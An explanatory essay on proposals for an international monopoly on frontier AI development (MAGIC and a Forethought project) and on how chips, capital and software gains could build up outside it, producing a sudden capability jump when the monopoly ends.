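# Capability overhang and the risk of a sudden jump when an international monopoly on frontier AI ends

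## What is an exclusive AI development body, and what is an overhang?

An exclusive AI development body (exclusive body for short) is a proposed international organisation that would be the only one allowed to develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Companies, universities and governments would have to keep their own AI development below a legal limit for as long as the monopoly lasted. Advocates want such a body because they expect competing companies and states to build very powerful systems before anyone knows how to control them.

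A second problem is that AI capabilities could jump suddenly if the monopoly ever ends. While the exclusive body works alone, factories may go on making AI chips for other customers, researchers elsewhere may go on finding better methods, and investors may hold capital ready. Once governments lift the ban, many actors could use all of this at the same time to build systems far beyond anything they had before. Writers on AI call the unused potential behind such a jump an overhang. The exclusive phase is the period when the monopoly holds, and the opening is the lifting of the monopoly, whether at once or in steps.

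Most of the proposals regulate computing power, or compute. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. Developers use compute for training and inference. In training, they feed a model large amounts of data and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. In inference, they run the finished model to do work, in one copy or many thousands. The ceiling is the limit on training for everyone outside the exclusive body, usually a maximum number of FLOP per model. These numbers are so large that they are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOM). One OOM is a factor of ten, and 2 OOM is a factor of 100.

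### The MAGIC proposal

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed such a body in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but one they cite is a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. MAGIC would be the world's only advanced AI facility. It would follow the security model of nuclear weapons programmes, with systems cut off from the internet, background checks, and non-compete clauses to keep scientists from joining similar projects after they leave.

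Outside the facility, a global moratorium would make any training run above a set size illegal. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) describes as around the size of ChatGPT. Signatory states would require cloud-computing providers, which already track the size of their customers' training runs, to block anything larger. A second, lower threshold would trigger audits and reporting but not a ban. Narrow AI, such as systems for medical imaging or fraud detection, would remain unrestricted. Member states would share the benefits, at first mainly scientific results from narrow systems, because sharing a result with one more country costs almost nothing.

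MAGIC would also be designed to move slowly. Its researchers would begin with models about as capable as existing ones and try to make them provably safe. If that worked, they would expand the models' abilities step by step. Otherwise, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough.

Hausenloy and colleagues give neither a date nor a condition for ending the moratorium. They discuss how to make it "sustainable in the long-term", and the only change they foresee to the ceiling is lowering it to offset improvements in algorithms. Miotti's paper gives no end date either, and in the statement he drafts for governments, he describes the body as "a long-term solution". He requires compelling evidence of safety before MAGIC itself may build powerful systems, but sets no condition under which anyone else may.

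Hausenloy and colleagues expect capital to keep flowing into AI and chips to become more powerful and cheaper, so that more and more actors could afford a forbidden training run. They treat this as an enforcement problem and propose tighter control of the chip supply chain. That is reasonable if the moratorium is permanent, but treaties lapse, members leave, and later governments may decide that the ban has served its purpose. In any of those cases, the accumulated capital and chips would become an overhang, which the proposal has no plan for.

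### Forethought's temporary monopoly

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note from the research organisation Forethought, calls for something more limited: "at least a short-term monopoly" on the development of AGI, mainly to gain time. During an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, a developer with no rivals could slow down. The author thinks that being able to pause occasionally, even for a few months, might be very valuable, partly because there would by then be many AI systems capable of doing safety research. A monopolist could also favour less dangerous uses of AI and more easily protect model weights from theft.

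The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation for communications satellites. A group of democracies led by the United States would found it and hire one or more companies to develop the AI. It would fund training runs perhaps 3 or 10 times larger than there would otherwise be, to put itself decisively ahead. Member countries could train a model above 10^27 FLOP only with the project's approval, and only under oversight to verify that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. That threshold is 1,000 times higher than MAGIC's, and because members could get approval to exceed it, the monopoly would be slightly incomplete from the start.

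Forethought's draft treaty is interim and requires "definitive arrangements" within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. It doesn't specify those arrangements, so the deadline is for making a decision, which could be to open the field to everyone or to renew the monopoly.

The voting rules indicate how an opening might come about. Passing intellectual property to private companies, releasing model weights and amending the treaty are major decisions that need a two-thirds majority. With 52% of the votes, the United States could block any of them but could not pass one alone. Raising the ceiling is not listed as a major decision, so on a plain reading it needs only a simple majority, and the United States could begin an opening by itself without amending the treaty. The author warns that the specifics are almost certainly wrong, so this reading should not be given too much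 weight, but a real treaty would have to settle what majority is needed to raise the ceiling.

In a footnote to the newsletter edition, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the author also reports being more hesitant about the idea than when first writing the piece. This is because the author now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve the problem of making AI systems do what people intend.

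### Where the idea of an overhang comes from

The idea of an overhang came from an argument about technology that did not involve a ban. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined the forecast that cheap hardware would bring human-level AI within a few decades, and considered what would happen if software turned out to be the bottleneck. Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a blog summary of their talk, explains that if hardware is scarce, the first human-level AI will use nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, leaving little to run more copies. If a missing insight is what holds AI back, hardware keeps improving while researchers look for it. Once they find it, they can immediately use the existing hardware to run many copies of the AI, or faster and larger versions. Sandberg called this surplus a "hardware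 overhang" and concluded that a late breakthrough would be more abrupt than an early one.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the idea to a wider audience in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In his model, as the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* summarises it, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", the difficulty of making further gains. Spare hardware lowers recalcitrance because a project might grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more machines.

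Critics replied that the surplus would never form. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* makes the case that any promising AI would already be running close to the limit of available hardware, because researchers would otherwise be leaving money on the table. This is a strong objection to an overhang that arises by accident. It is a much weaker one when there is a ceiling, because then the law keeps developers from using the chips, whatever they would gain by it. (The chips need not sit idle either. Their owners can use them for permitted work and switch them over later.)

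The word has since taken on several meanings. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* applies it to new algorithms that suddenly get far more out of existing machines. Stein-Perlman, in *Taboo “compute overhang”*, found that researchers he knew defined the term differently, and advised people to avoid it or define it each time. His own definition, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, is the closest to the one needed here. He measures an overhang by how far the top developers could improve their systems in a short time "if they wanted to and were allowed to". For a restriction on training to lead to rapid progress later, he adds, someone must suddenly reverse or evade it, and progress must be able to get most of the way back to where it would have been without the restriction.

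Under an exclusive body, the overhang is the gap between what outside actors could build with the resources they hold and what they are allowed to build. Sandberg's argument was about inference, or how many copies of a finished system people could run. A limit on training instead restricts the creation of the system itself, though after the monopoly ends, outside actors could use the same chips to train a model and then run it at scale.

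Since early 2026, people have also used "capability overhang" to mean something different. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) defines it as the gap between what AI systems can now do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from them. Osborne's *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) applies the phrase to countries that make little use of AI, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had heard the concept repeatedly at that year's World Economic Forum in Davos. People can close this gap by making better use of existing models, without training new ones, whereas the overhang behind a ceiling consists of models that outsiders have not built.

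### How a monopoly differs from a pause

Most of the published argument about overhangs concerns pauses, in which nobody may develop more advanced AI. *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans at all cognitive tasks) for 20 years, begins with a pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) also proposes one. The world's best AI system stays roughly the same throughout a pause, whereas under a monopoly one organisation keeps developing better systems.

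To compare the two cases, it helps to have a single scale for how advanced a system is. Effective compute is a rough one. It multiplies the compute spent on training by the gain in software efficiency since some base year:

effective compute = training FLOP × software gain

Suppose better methods have cut the FLOP needed for a given result to a tenth of what it was in the base year. A run of 10^24 FLOP then counts as 10^25 FLOP of effective compute. A ceiling fixed in FLOP therefore permits more capable models as methods improve, which is why Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to lower it over time.

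Three levels on this scale matter at the opening:

- **L**, what outsiders have: the best system they have built under the ceiling.
- **B**, what the exclusive body has: the best system it has built and tested.
- **P**, what outsiders could build soon after the opening, with the chips, methods and money they hold.

The overhang is the distance from L to P. Catch-up is the part of the jump that brings outsiders up to B, a level at which the exclusive body already has experience. Overshoot is any part of the jump beyond B, to levels nobody has tested. Neither term is standard. The distinction is introduced here because writing about pauses, during which the frontier stands still, has had little need for it.

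In each row of this invented example, the outsiders are at 10^27 and could reach 10^29, so the overhang is 2 orders of magnitude.

| Case | L | B | P | Catch-up | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, ceiling at the old frontier | 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^29 | none | 2 OOM |
| Monopoly, slow exclusive body | 10^27 | 10^28 | 10^29 | 1 OOM | 1 OOM |
| Monopoly, fast exclusive body | 10^27 | 10^30 | 10^29 | 2 OOM | none |

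After a pause, the whole jump is overshoot, except for a little catch-up if the ceiling lies below models that companies had built before the ban. After a monopoly, how much of the jump is overshoot depends on how far the exclusive body has gone. MAGIC, which would stop whenever its researchers could not show that their models were safe, might spend years in or near the first row. Forethought's project, with training runs half an OOM to a full OOM larger than would otherwise happen, is meant to reach the third. So a warning about overhang from the pause debate may apply almost unchanged to one kind of exclusive body and hardly at all to another.

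The levels also affect each other, which is not true in a pause. What the exclusive body learns can reach outsiders through leaks or publication, and P then rises even if nobody buys more chips. Hausenloy and colleagues give an example. MAGIC might look for ways to get the same ability from smaller opaque models, to make its systems easier to control. The same techniques could make the largest existing models significantly more capable if they were released, so Hausenloy and colleagues want MAGIC to vet research before sharing it, even with member countries. Releasing model weights would bring outsiders to B immediately, without any training, and they could start building from there.

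Effective compute is only a proxy, and it can mislead when architectures differ. MAGIC is supposed to develop new, safer architectures, while outsiders might scale up the older kind once the ceiling is lifted. Two systems could then have the same effective compute but behave quite differently, and MAGIC's years of testing would be less informative about the outsiders' system than the word "catch-up" suggests.

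## What builds up outside the exclusive body?

How far outsiders could jump when the monopoly ends depends on the chips they own, the money they can raise and the methods they know. A ceiling on training does not directly stop any of these from growing. But someone has to keep paying for them while frontier training is illegal, so their growth depends on which other uses of AI are allowed in the meantime and how profitable those uses are.

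### Chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, reports in its *Trends in AI* dashboard (2026) that the computing performance a dollar buys has grown by 49% a year since 2023. At that rate, a fixed budget buys about seven times as much after five years. But growth was only 6% a year up to mid-2024, and then performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. A short exclusive phase could therefore fall within a period of slow growth or include a whole new generation of chips.

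The installed stock grows much faster, because buyers also spend more each year. Epoch AI measures it in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips that would have the same peak performance. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were already running. It also estimates that the stock tripled that year. Sales have kept climbing since. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPU chips alone reached 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, double the quarter before.

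It is easy to confuse growth in the stock with growth in sales. The dashboard's figure of 2.5 times a year is for the computing power sold each quarter. That rate is down from about 6 times in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, though it is not statistically significant. But slower sales growth, or even none, would not stop the stock from growing. If it tripled to 20 million in 2025, buyers added about 13 million in that year alone. Suppose a ban froze sales at that level. The stock would still triple again, in three years instead of one. If the ban cut sales in half, tripling would take six years. (Both sums ignore chips that wear out.)

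The size of the largest data centre also matters, because developers usually train a big model on chips that sit close together and exchange data quickly. Epoch AI finds that this size has doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September 2024, the largest was Colossus 1 in Memphis, with 100,000 H100-equivalents. Its successor, Colossus 2, now has about 1.5 million, and Meta plans a site with 3.7 million by January 2028.

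An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second. If a training run achieved 40% of that peak, Colossus 2 would reach MAGIC's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about half an hour and Forethought's threshold of 10^27 in 19 days. So with a ceiling as low as MAGIC's, outsiders would have a large hardware overhang on the first day of the ban.

A ceiling would probably slow the growth of the largest sites more than the growth of the total stock of chips. A company that only runs models can spread them over many ordinary data centres and has less reason to put millions of chips in one place. Outsiders could then own plenty of chips when the monopoly ends but have no site suited to the largest training run. They would have to link several sites or build a new one, and a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI's dashboard.

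### Would a ban slow chip-making?

All of this assumes that factories keep producing. *Against “argument from overhang risk”*, an essay drafted in August 2023, argues that they would produce less under a pause. It predicts less investment in chip design, fewer new factories, fewer chips, less research and fewer people entering the field, because demand from AI companies drives all of these. Each is a bottleneck, and some steps must happen in sequence, so working through the overhang might take nearly as long as the progress it replaced would have taken. The essay accepts that a sharp spike would be less surprising if a pause held back only one input while the others continued.

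The author treats the 2023 chip shortage as strong evidence. If manufacturers were too cautious to meet demand during a boom, they would be even more cautious after losing their largest customers.

Commenters replied that those customers matter less than the essay assumes. Nvidia also sells graphics cards for video games, and demand for chips to run existing models would keep rising during a pause. Some thought supply was the real limit, because factories take time to build and a near-monopolist profits by selling less than buyers want. In that case, losing some demand would shorten the queue for chips without reducing output much. One commenter added that existing commitments would keep chip research going for a few years, and doubted that a pause would deter people from joining the field unless it had already lasted at least five years and the whole world expected it to continue.

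The 2025 figures support the commenters on the main point. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of that year. With the frontier laboratories of Google and Meta included, the total is probably still under half. These shares include compute the companies use to serve customers, so frontier training uses less. The rest of the world's AI compute goes to smaller developers, openly released models, image and video generation, biology, robotics, and the systems that choose advertisements and posts on social media. A ban on frontier training would therefore remove a minority of the demand for chips.

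But that minority is growing. OpenAI's compute has roughly quadrupled each year while the world's total has tripled. In Epoch AI's illustration, if OpenAI and Anthropic kept growing a third faster than the total, their combined share would rise from 20% to about 80% within five years. The later governments create an exclusive body, the more the chip industry will depend on the companies the body shuts out. Demand for running models also depends partly on the release of new ones. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, largely because customers wanted its latest models for programming and other long tasks. If outside models stop improving much, that growth should flatten once customers have adopted the existing models. A ban would probably slow the growth of chip sales considerably, but sales would not soon fall.

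The guess depends on whether companies may keep running the models they have already trained. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP. That is 100 times MAGIC's ceiling. If a treaty also withdrew existing models above the ceiling, AI companies would lose much of what they sell, and demand for chips could collapse.

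The essay and the replies are about a pause, and a monopoly should reduce chip demand less than a pause would. The exclusive body would be a large customer, especially in Forethought's version, with its outsized training runs. Its orders would fund the design of new chips that outsiders could also buy. If it also licensed its models, outsiders would need chips to run them, and that demand would grow as the models improved. However, any chips the exclusive body bought would be unavailable to outsiders.

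Owners can usually switch chips from running models to training them, but a long ban on large training runs might make the chips outside the exclusive body less suitable for training. Epoch AI reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6 times. Agents depend heavily on memory and on communication between chips, which training also needs, so the trend so far does little to reduce an overhang. But if outsiders could not do large training runs for years, manufacturers might drop features that only training requires. The count in H100-equivalents would then overstate what outsiders could do with their chips.

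A commenter on the essay estimated that a given sum would buy 64 times as much compute after a three-year pause, assuming three new generations of Nvidia graphics cards, each four times better than the last. That estimate is far too high, since the improvement over three years is about 3.3 times at Epoch AI's measured rate and only about 8 times at the faster rate since mid-2024.

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave overhang as a reason for his company to move quickly. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, in the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that this was an excuse, because Altman then rushed to build far more hardware. That may be fair to Altman, but it doesn't affect whether chips would pile up under a ban. If anything, because of the new data centres, a ban starting now would begin with a much larger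 overhang than one starting in 2023.

### Capital

Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. It calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. These companies' capital spending was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

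During a ban, companies can build up the ability to raise money quickly, but not a large reserve of idle cash. The AI boom has no such reserve behind it, and money that companies don't spend on training would go to shareholders, lenders or other industries. Their ability to raise money quickly depends on how profitable investors expect frontier AI to be once it is legal.

During the exclusive phase, investors would have good reason to fund data centres that serve existing models, power supply, chip factories and the narrow AI systems that MAGIC would leave unrestricted. Some might also fund small research teams as a bet on the monopoly ending. Investors would have no reason to fund ever-larger training runs, whose cost has been growing by a factor of 3.5 a year.

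The same commenter who predicted 64 times more compute per dollar also assumed that the largest actors' willingness to pay for a single run would double every year of a pause, making it 8 times higher after three years. The essay's author found it implausible that companies would keep steadily raising their budgets for a product they were not allowed to make, particularly if the pause lasted ten years. In the case of a pause, the author's argument is stronger, because nobody would know what the next, larger model could do and investors would be risking money on an untried experiment.

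A monopoly changes this, because outsiders can watch the exclusive body. If it trains a model 100 times larger than theirs and member states earn a great deal from it, investors will know roughly what they are buying and might pay for a run of that size immediately. If the exclusive body stalls, or its largest models turn out to be dangerous or disappointing, investors will be more careful. Money should therefore be easier to raise for catching up with the exclusive body than for overtaking it, because overtaking it would mean funding something untried.

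### Preparing for a known opening date

If companies know in advance when the monopoly will end, they can prepare for it. A company that starts building a gigawatt-scale data centre only on that day will wait about two years for it, while rivals that started earlier are already training models. It will also have to order chips at the same time as everyone else.

If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, a dollar spent on chips a year before the opening buys about a third less computing than a dollar spent on the day, so nobody would stockpile idle chips ten years ahead. But owners can rent chips out for permitted work until the opening and earn back some or all of the cost. A stockpile would therefore consist mainly of chips already in use, together with buildings and power connections, and most of it would probably appear in the last two or three years before the opening.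 Governments could discourage stockpiling by keeping the end date uncertain, so that nobody could time their purchases.

US export controls offer a partial comparison, because Chinese companies could see the rules tightening and buy chips in advance. Nvidia designed the H20, a weakened chip, for the Chinese market, and in April 2025 the US government began to require a licence to export it. Epoch AI estimates that spending on the H20 rose from $1.75 billion in the first quarter of 2024 to $4.43 billion in the first quarter of 2025, the last full quarter before the new rule, and had fallen to $0.21 billion by the third quarter of 2025. Companies bought the H20 even though it offered only about a third of the performance per dollar of an H100.

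These figures are compatible with stockpiling but are weak evidence for it. In a last-minute rush, each quarter's increase should have been larger than the one before, but the increases shrank from about $1 billion in the second quarter of 2024 to $0.4 billion in the first quarter of 2025. Nvidia may have been unable to supply more, or Chinese companies may have bought only what they needed at the time. Buyers would also have a different motive before an opening. Chinese buyers were about to lose their supply, whereas outsiders could still buy chips after the opening, though a surge in demand would make them wait longer and pay more.

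### Research below the ceiling

Researchers outside the exclusive body could keep looking for better methods as long as their experiments stayed under the compute ceiling. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much such a limit would hamper them. It catalogues 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. All 36 concern pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a huge body of text. Barnett used each innovation's original paper to estimate the total FLOP of its experiments and the speed of the hardware, then counted how many innovations would have fitted under various caps.

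About half of the 36 innovations would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and about half under a cap of eight H100 chips. Nine needed a negligible number of FLOP because they are faster ways of doing the same calculation, so nobody had to train a whole model to check them. Some of these nine still required a lot of hardware for a short test. The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight processors.

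An exclusive body's ceiling would be looser than Barnett's caps, which limit the total operations or total hardware a researcher may use. MAGIC's ceiling limits the size of each training run but allows any number of smaller ones. At 10^24 FLOP, it is also 25,000 times the total compute budget of the transformer paper.

The ceiling would matter more over time. Excluding innovations that needed negligible FLOP, the compute used to develop an innovation has grown about 2.5 times a year, and Barnett projects a median of 10^24 FLOP by 2028. That figure covers all of a paper's experiments, so a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP per run would still permit more than half of the work. If the trend continued, the median would reach Forethought's 10^27 FLOP around 2035.

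Barnett's estimates probably understate the compute that research needs, because papers leave out failed experiments and he did not count later tests at larger scale. He also had no access to the methods that companies keep secret. On the other hand, researchers with little compute would use it more carefully than the researchers he studied did. A more serious limitation for the question of overhang is that he counts innovations without weighting them by their contribution to progress. Half of the innovations could account for much more or much less than half of the progress.

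### How fast does software improve?

The most common estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given result falls by a factor of about 3 each year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which compared hundreds of models by how well they predict the next piece of text. The International AI Safety Report gives a range of 2 to 6 for this yearly factor.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) includes a more direct measure of how quickly others can catch up. It compares the first model to reach a given level of capability with later models that reached it using less compute. The compute needed fell by a median factor of about 10 a year, but individual cases ranged from 2 to 400, and the paper describes the method as "quite unreliable" because there is so little data. Short gaps between models badly distort the yearly rate. If two models came out a month apart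 and the second used a fifth of the compute, the yearly factor would be 5^12, or more than 200 million.

It makes sense for catch-up to be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers can copy published methods and train on text written by stronger models, neither of which helps the leader go further. Under a monopoly, this advantage depends on whether outsiders can use the exclusive body's models at all.

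Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score also falls, by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. This is the price customers pay to run a model, and its decline reflects cheaper hardware and competition as well as better software, so it doesn't measure how much less compute a developer needs for training.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, notes that existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude. Over five years, a rate of 3 times a year compounds to 243 times (2.4 OOM), and a rate of 10 times a year to 100,000 times (5 OOM). Most of that progress probably would not become available to outsiders at the opening. If all of it did, the uncertainty about software would far outweigh everything else.

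### Usable and latent gains

A method that works below the ceiling makes the outsiders' permitted models better as soon as they adopt it. It raises what they have and what they could build by the same factor, so the gap between the two stays the same. This is easiest to see with the levels L (the best system outsiders have) and P (the best they could build soon after the opening). Let C be the ceiling and R the largest run that outsiders could carry out soon after the opening, both in FLOP. Let u be the software gain that they can use below the ceiling, and h the further gain that is available only above it. Then:

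L = C × u

P = R × u × h

P / L = (R / C) × h

Only the latent gain, h, adds to the jump, because the usable gain, u, cancels out. A gain may be latent because the method helps only in large runs, or because the treaty forbids the method even in small runs. In the five-year example at 3 times a year, software adds nothing to the jump if all 2.4 OOM are usable, and 1.2 OOM if half of them are latent.

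The commenter who expected a 64-fold hardware gain multiplied it by an equal gain from algorithms and 8 times more spending to get a jump of about 32,000 times. The commenter overlooked that, with a fixed ceiling, companies would already have been using much of the algorithmic gain.

But the ceiling may not stay fixed, and MAGIC's is meant to fall as algorithms improve. If it falls from C to C / u, then L stays at C while P still rises, and the gap becomes (R / C) × u × h. The usable gains no longer cancel, and in the five-year example they add the full 2.4 OOM to the jump. Lowering the ceiling keeps outsiders' models from growing steadily more capable, perhaps until they are dangerous, as they could under a fixed ceiling, but it also makes the eventual opening more abrupt.

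If the ceiling is fixed, the size of the jump depends on how much of software progress needs scale. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, sorted well-known advances into compute-independent ones, which help at any size, and compute-dependent ones, which bring most of their benefit in large runs. They measured each advance by its compute-equivalent gain, the compute that the old method needs divided by the compute that the new one needs for the same performance. These are their estimates from published results:

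| Advance | What it does | Gain in training | Depends on scale? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Processes all the words of a text in parallel | 20–50× | Yes |
| Mixture of experts | Uses only part of the model for each word | 7–11× | Yes |
| Sparse attention | Relates each word to only some of the earlier ones | 4.8–7× | Yes |
| Multi-query attention | Saves memory when the model runs | about 1× | Yes |
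| Rotary position embeddings | Represents the order of words better | 1.7× | No |
| Layer normalisation | Keeps values inside the network in a steady range | 1.67× | No |
| FlashAttention | Moves less data within the chip | 1×, but 2–4× faster | No |

The large gains are all compute-dependent. Sanderson and colleagues tested most of these advances on two small models, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Sparse attention roughly doubled the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in the smaller model but raised it only slightly in the larger one, which fits their theory. Unexpectedly, the three compute-independent advances together gave a gain of 3.5 times in the smaller model but only 1.8 times in the larger. Two models that differ in size by a factor of about two can't show what happens at the frontier, where models are thousands of times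 larger.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that most software progress depends on scale. The paper tries to explain an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers first removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. All the improvements they tested accounted for a total efficiency gain of less than 10 times. Combining improvements made the model 7.9 times more efficient than an older type of network, much less than the 21.7 times suggested by multiplying the separate gains.

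Next, they trained transformers and LSTMs, an older architecture, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at an easy accuracy target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 training runs, they could account for a 3,360-fold total gain. The switch from LSTMs to transformers and a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data made up 88% of that gain, measured in orders of magnitude.

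These results don't show that 88% of future gains will be latent. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figure depends on a very long extrapolation. It also comes overwhelmingly from one invention, the transformer, in 2017. The later changes to the transformer that Gundlach and colleagues tested helped about equally at every size, so people working below a ceiling could have used them immediately. And since outsiders already train transformers, the advantage that transformers gain from size is part of what a larger run (R) would give them, rather than a latent gain.

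The evidence therefore suggests that ordinary improvements are mostly usable and that large latent gains are rare. h will stay close to 1 unless somebody discovers another method like the transformer during the exclusive phase, in which case it could be 10 or more. Because such discoveries are so irregular, a yearly average is a poor guide to h.

These studies leave out the biggest recent change, the arrival in September 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Much of that improvement comes from training done after pretraining, and Barnett notes that this later training has generally used much less compute. If so, outsiders could obtain a good part of the gain while staying below a compute ceiling.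 But developers have been spending more and more on this later training, and a treaty that counts all stages of training towards the ceiling would make some of the gain latent.

Finding a compute-dependent method also takes much less compute than proving that it works. The transformer paper's training runs would fit easily under any of the proposed ceilings, yet most of the benefit came in far larger runs. Outsiders could reach the opening with many promising ideas, no large-scale results to help them choose, and engineers out of practice at very large runs. Everyone would be in that position after a pause, but under a monopoly the exclusive body would have spent years finding out which ideas work at scale. A leak or a decision to publish could give outsiders those answers at once, so the latent gain available to them would depend largely on how well the body had kept its secrets.

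## How large could the jump be?

How fully outsiders could use their chips, money and methods when the monopoly ends depends on how well a developer recovers after years of standing still. *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman's essay for AI Impacts, compares two simple models of this recovery.

### Back to the trend, or on at the old pace

In one model, progress follows an underlying curve, and a developer that stops and restarts soon catches up with the curve. In the other, the developer resumes from the level where it stopped and grows at the same rate as before, so a five-year stop leaves it permanently five years behind.

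*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, a five-year ban would end in a jump of five orders of magnitude if developers catch up to the old trend. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes this worry, in which growth after a five-year ban is extremely rapid until capabilities are back on their old path. If developers only resume the old pace, there is no jump, and outsiders gain one order of magnitude in the year after the ban ends, as in any other year.

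Stein-Perlman asks how much weaker than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, a model trained with the same amount of compute in 2018 would have been. If it would have been almost as good, compute accounts for most of the capability, and outsiders could leap ahead as soon as they could pay for a large run. If it would have been far worse, the important question is what developers learned in between and how much of that they could have learned without building larger models. Stein-Perlman thinks the answer is somewhere in the middle but doesn't know where.

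He gives two reasons why a full return to the trend is unrealistic after a ban. First, a ban interrupts the iteration that developers learn from. A run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if they had done one of 10^27 FLOP the year before. Second, it interrupts the process by which AI progress leads to further progress. Better models help with research, bring in revenue, attract investors and skilled staff, and generate data for training the next models.

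Inexperience with large runs can lead developers to waste compute. In 2020, for example, researchers used fairly small models to work out how to divide a training budget between a bigger model and more data. They got the rule wrong, partly because their models were so small, and the mistake wasted more compute as runs grew. A better rule followed in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the correction made the large runs of 2023 more compute-efficient by a factor of 3.7, assuming developers had been following the old rule. A similar mistake in the outsiders' first large run would reduce their jump by more than half an OOM.

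An exclusive body would keep some of these feedback loops going through the example it sets for investors and any models it licenses. Outsiders should therefore get closer to the trend than they would after a pause, at least up to the level the exclusive body has reached, because beyond that level they would have no one to learn from.

### An illustrative example

Suppose the exclusive phase lasts five years and the ceiling is fixed at the size of the largest training run before the ban. The illustrative numbers below are orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute, measured from the outsiders' best system at the start of that phase.

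The largest run that outsiders could carry out grows by 0.4 OOM a year, or about 2.5 times. Their methods improve 3 times a year, and half of that gain, measured in OOMs, is usable below the ceiling. At the opening:

hardware = 5 × 0.4 = 2.0 OOM

software = 5 × log10(3) = 2.4 OOM, of which 1.2 is usable

what outsiders have (L) = 1.2

what they could build (P) = 2.0 + 2.4 = 4.4

overhang = 4.4 − 1.2 = 3.2

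So outsiders could soon train a system with about 1,600 times the effective compute of their best permitted one. How much of that would be new to the world depends on B, the level that the exclusive body has reached and tested:

| Exclusive body | B | Catch-up | Overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Moderate | 3.5 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| Fast | 4.4 | 3.2 | none |

The jump is the same size in every row, but more of it takes place in untested territory if the exclusive body is more cautious. For each OOM the body holds back, one OOM of the jump changes from catch-up to overshoot. This is a problem for a design like MAGIC, which would stop wherever its researchers could no longer show that their models were safe. If governments then opened the field anyway, the outsiders' overshoot would begin at the point where those researchers had decided to stop.

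A fast exclusive body isn't necessarily safer overall, because it would have to build the more powerful systems itself and could cause an accident in doing so. But a government that wants a cautious body needs a plan for what outsiders do once the monopoly ends, and the slower the body goes, the more that plan matters.

The example assumes that outsiders can put everything they hold to use. If Stein-Perlman is right about the value of experience, they will fall short, and any shortfall will shrink the overshoot. If they manage only half of the 3.2 OOM, for instance, they reach 2.8, which is below the moderate body's 3.5 but still 0.8 OOM past the slow body.

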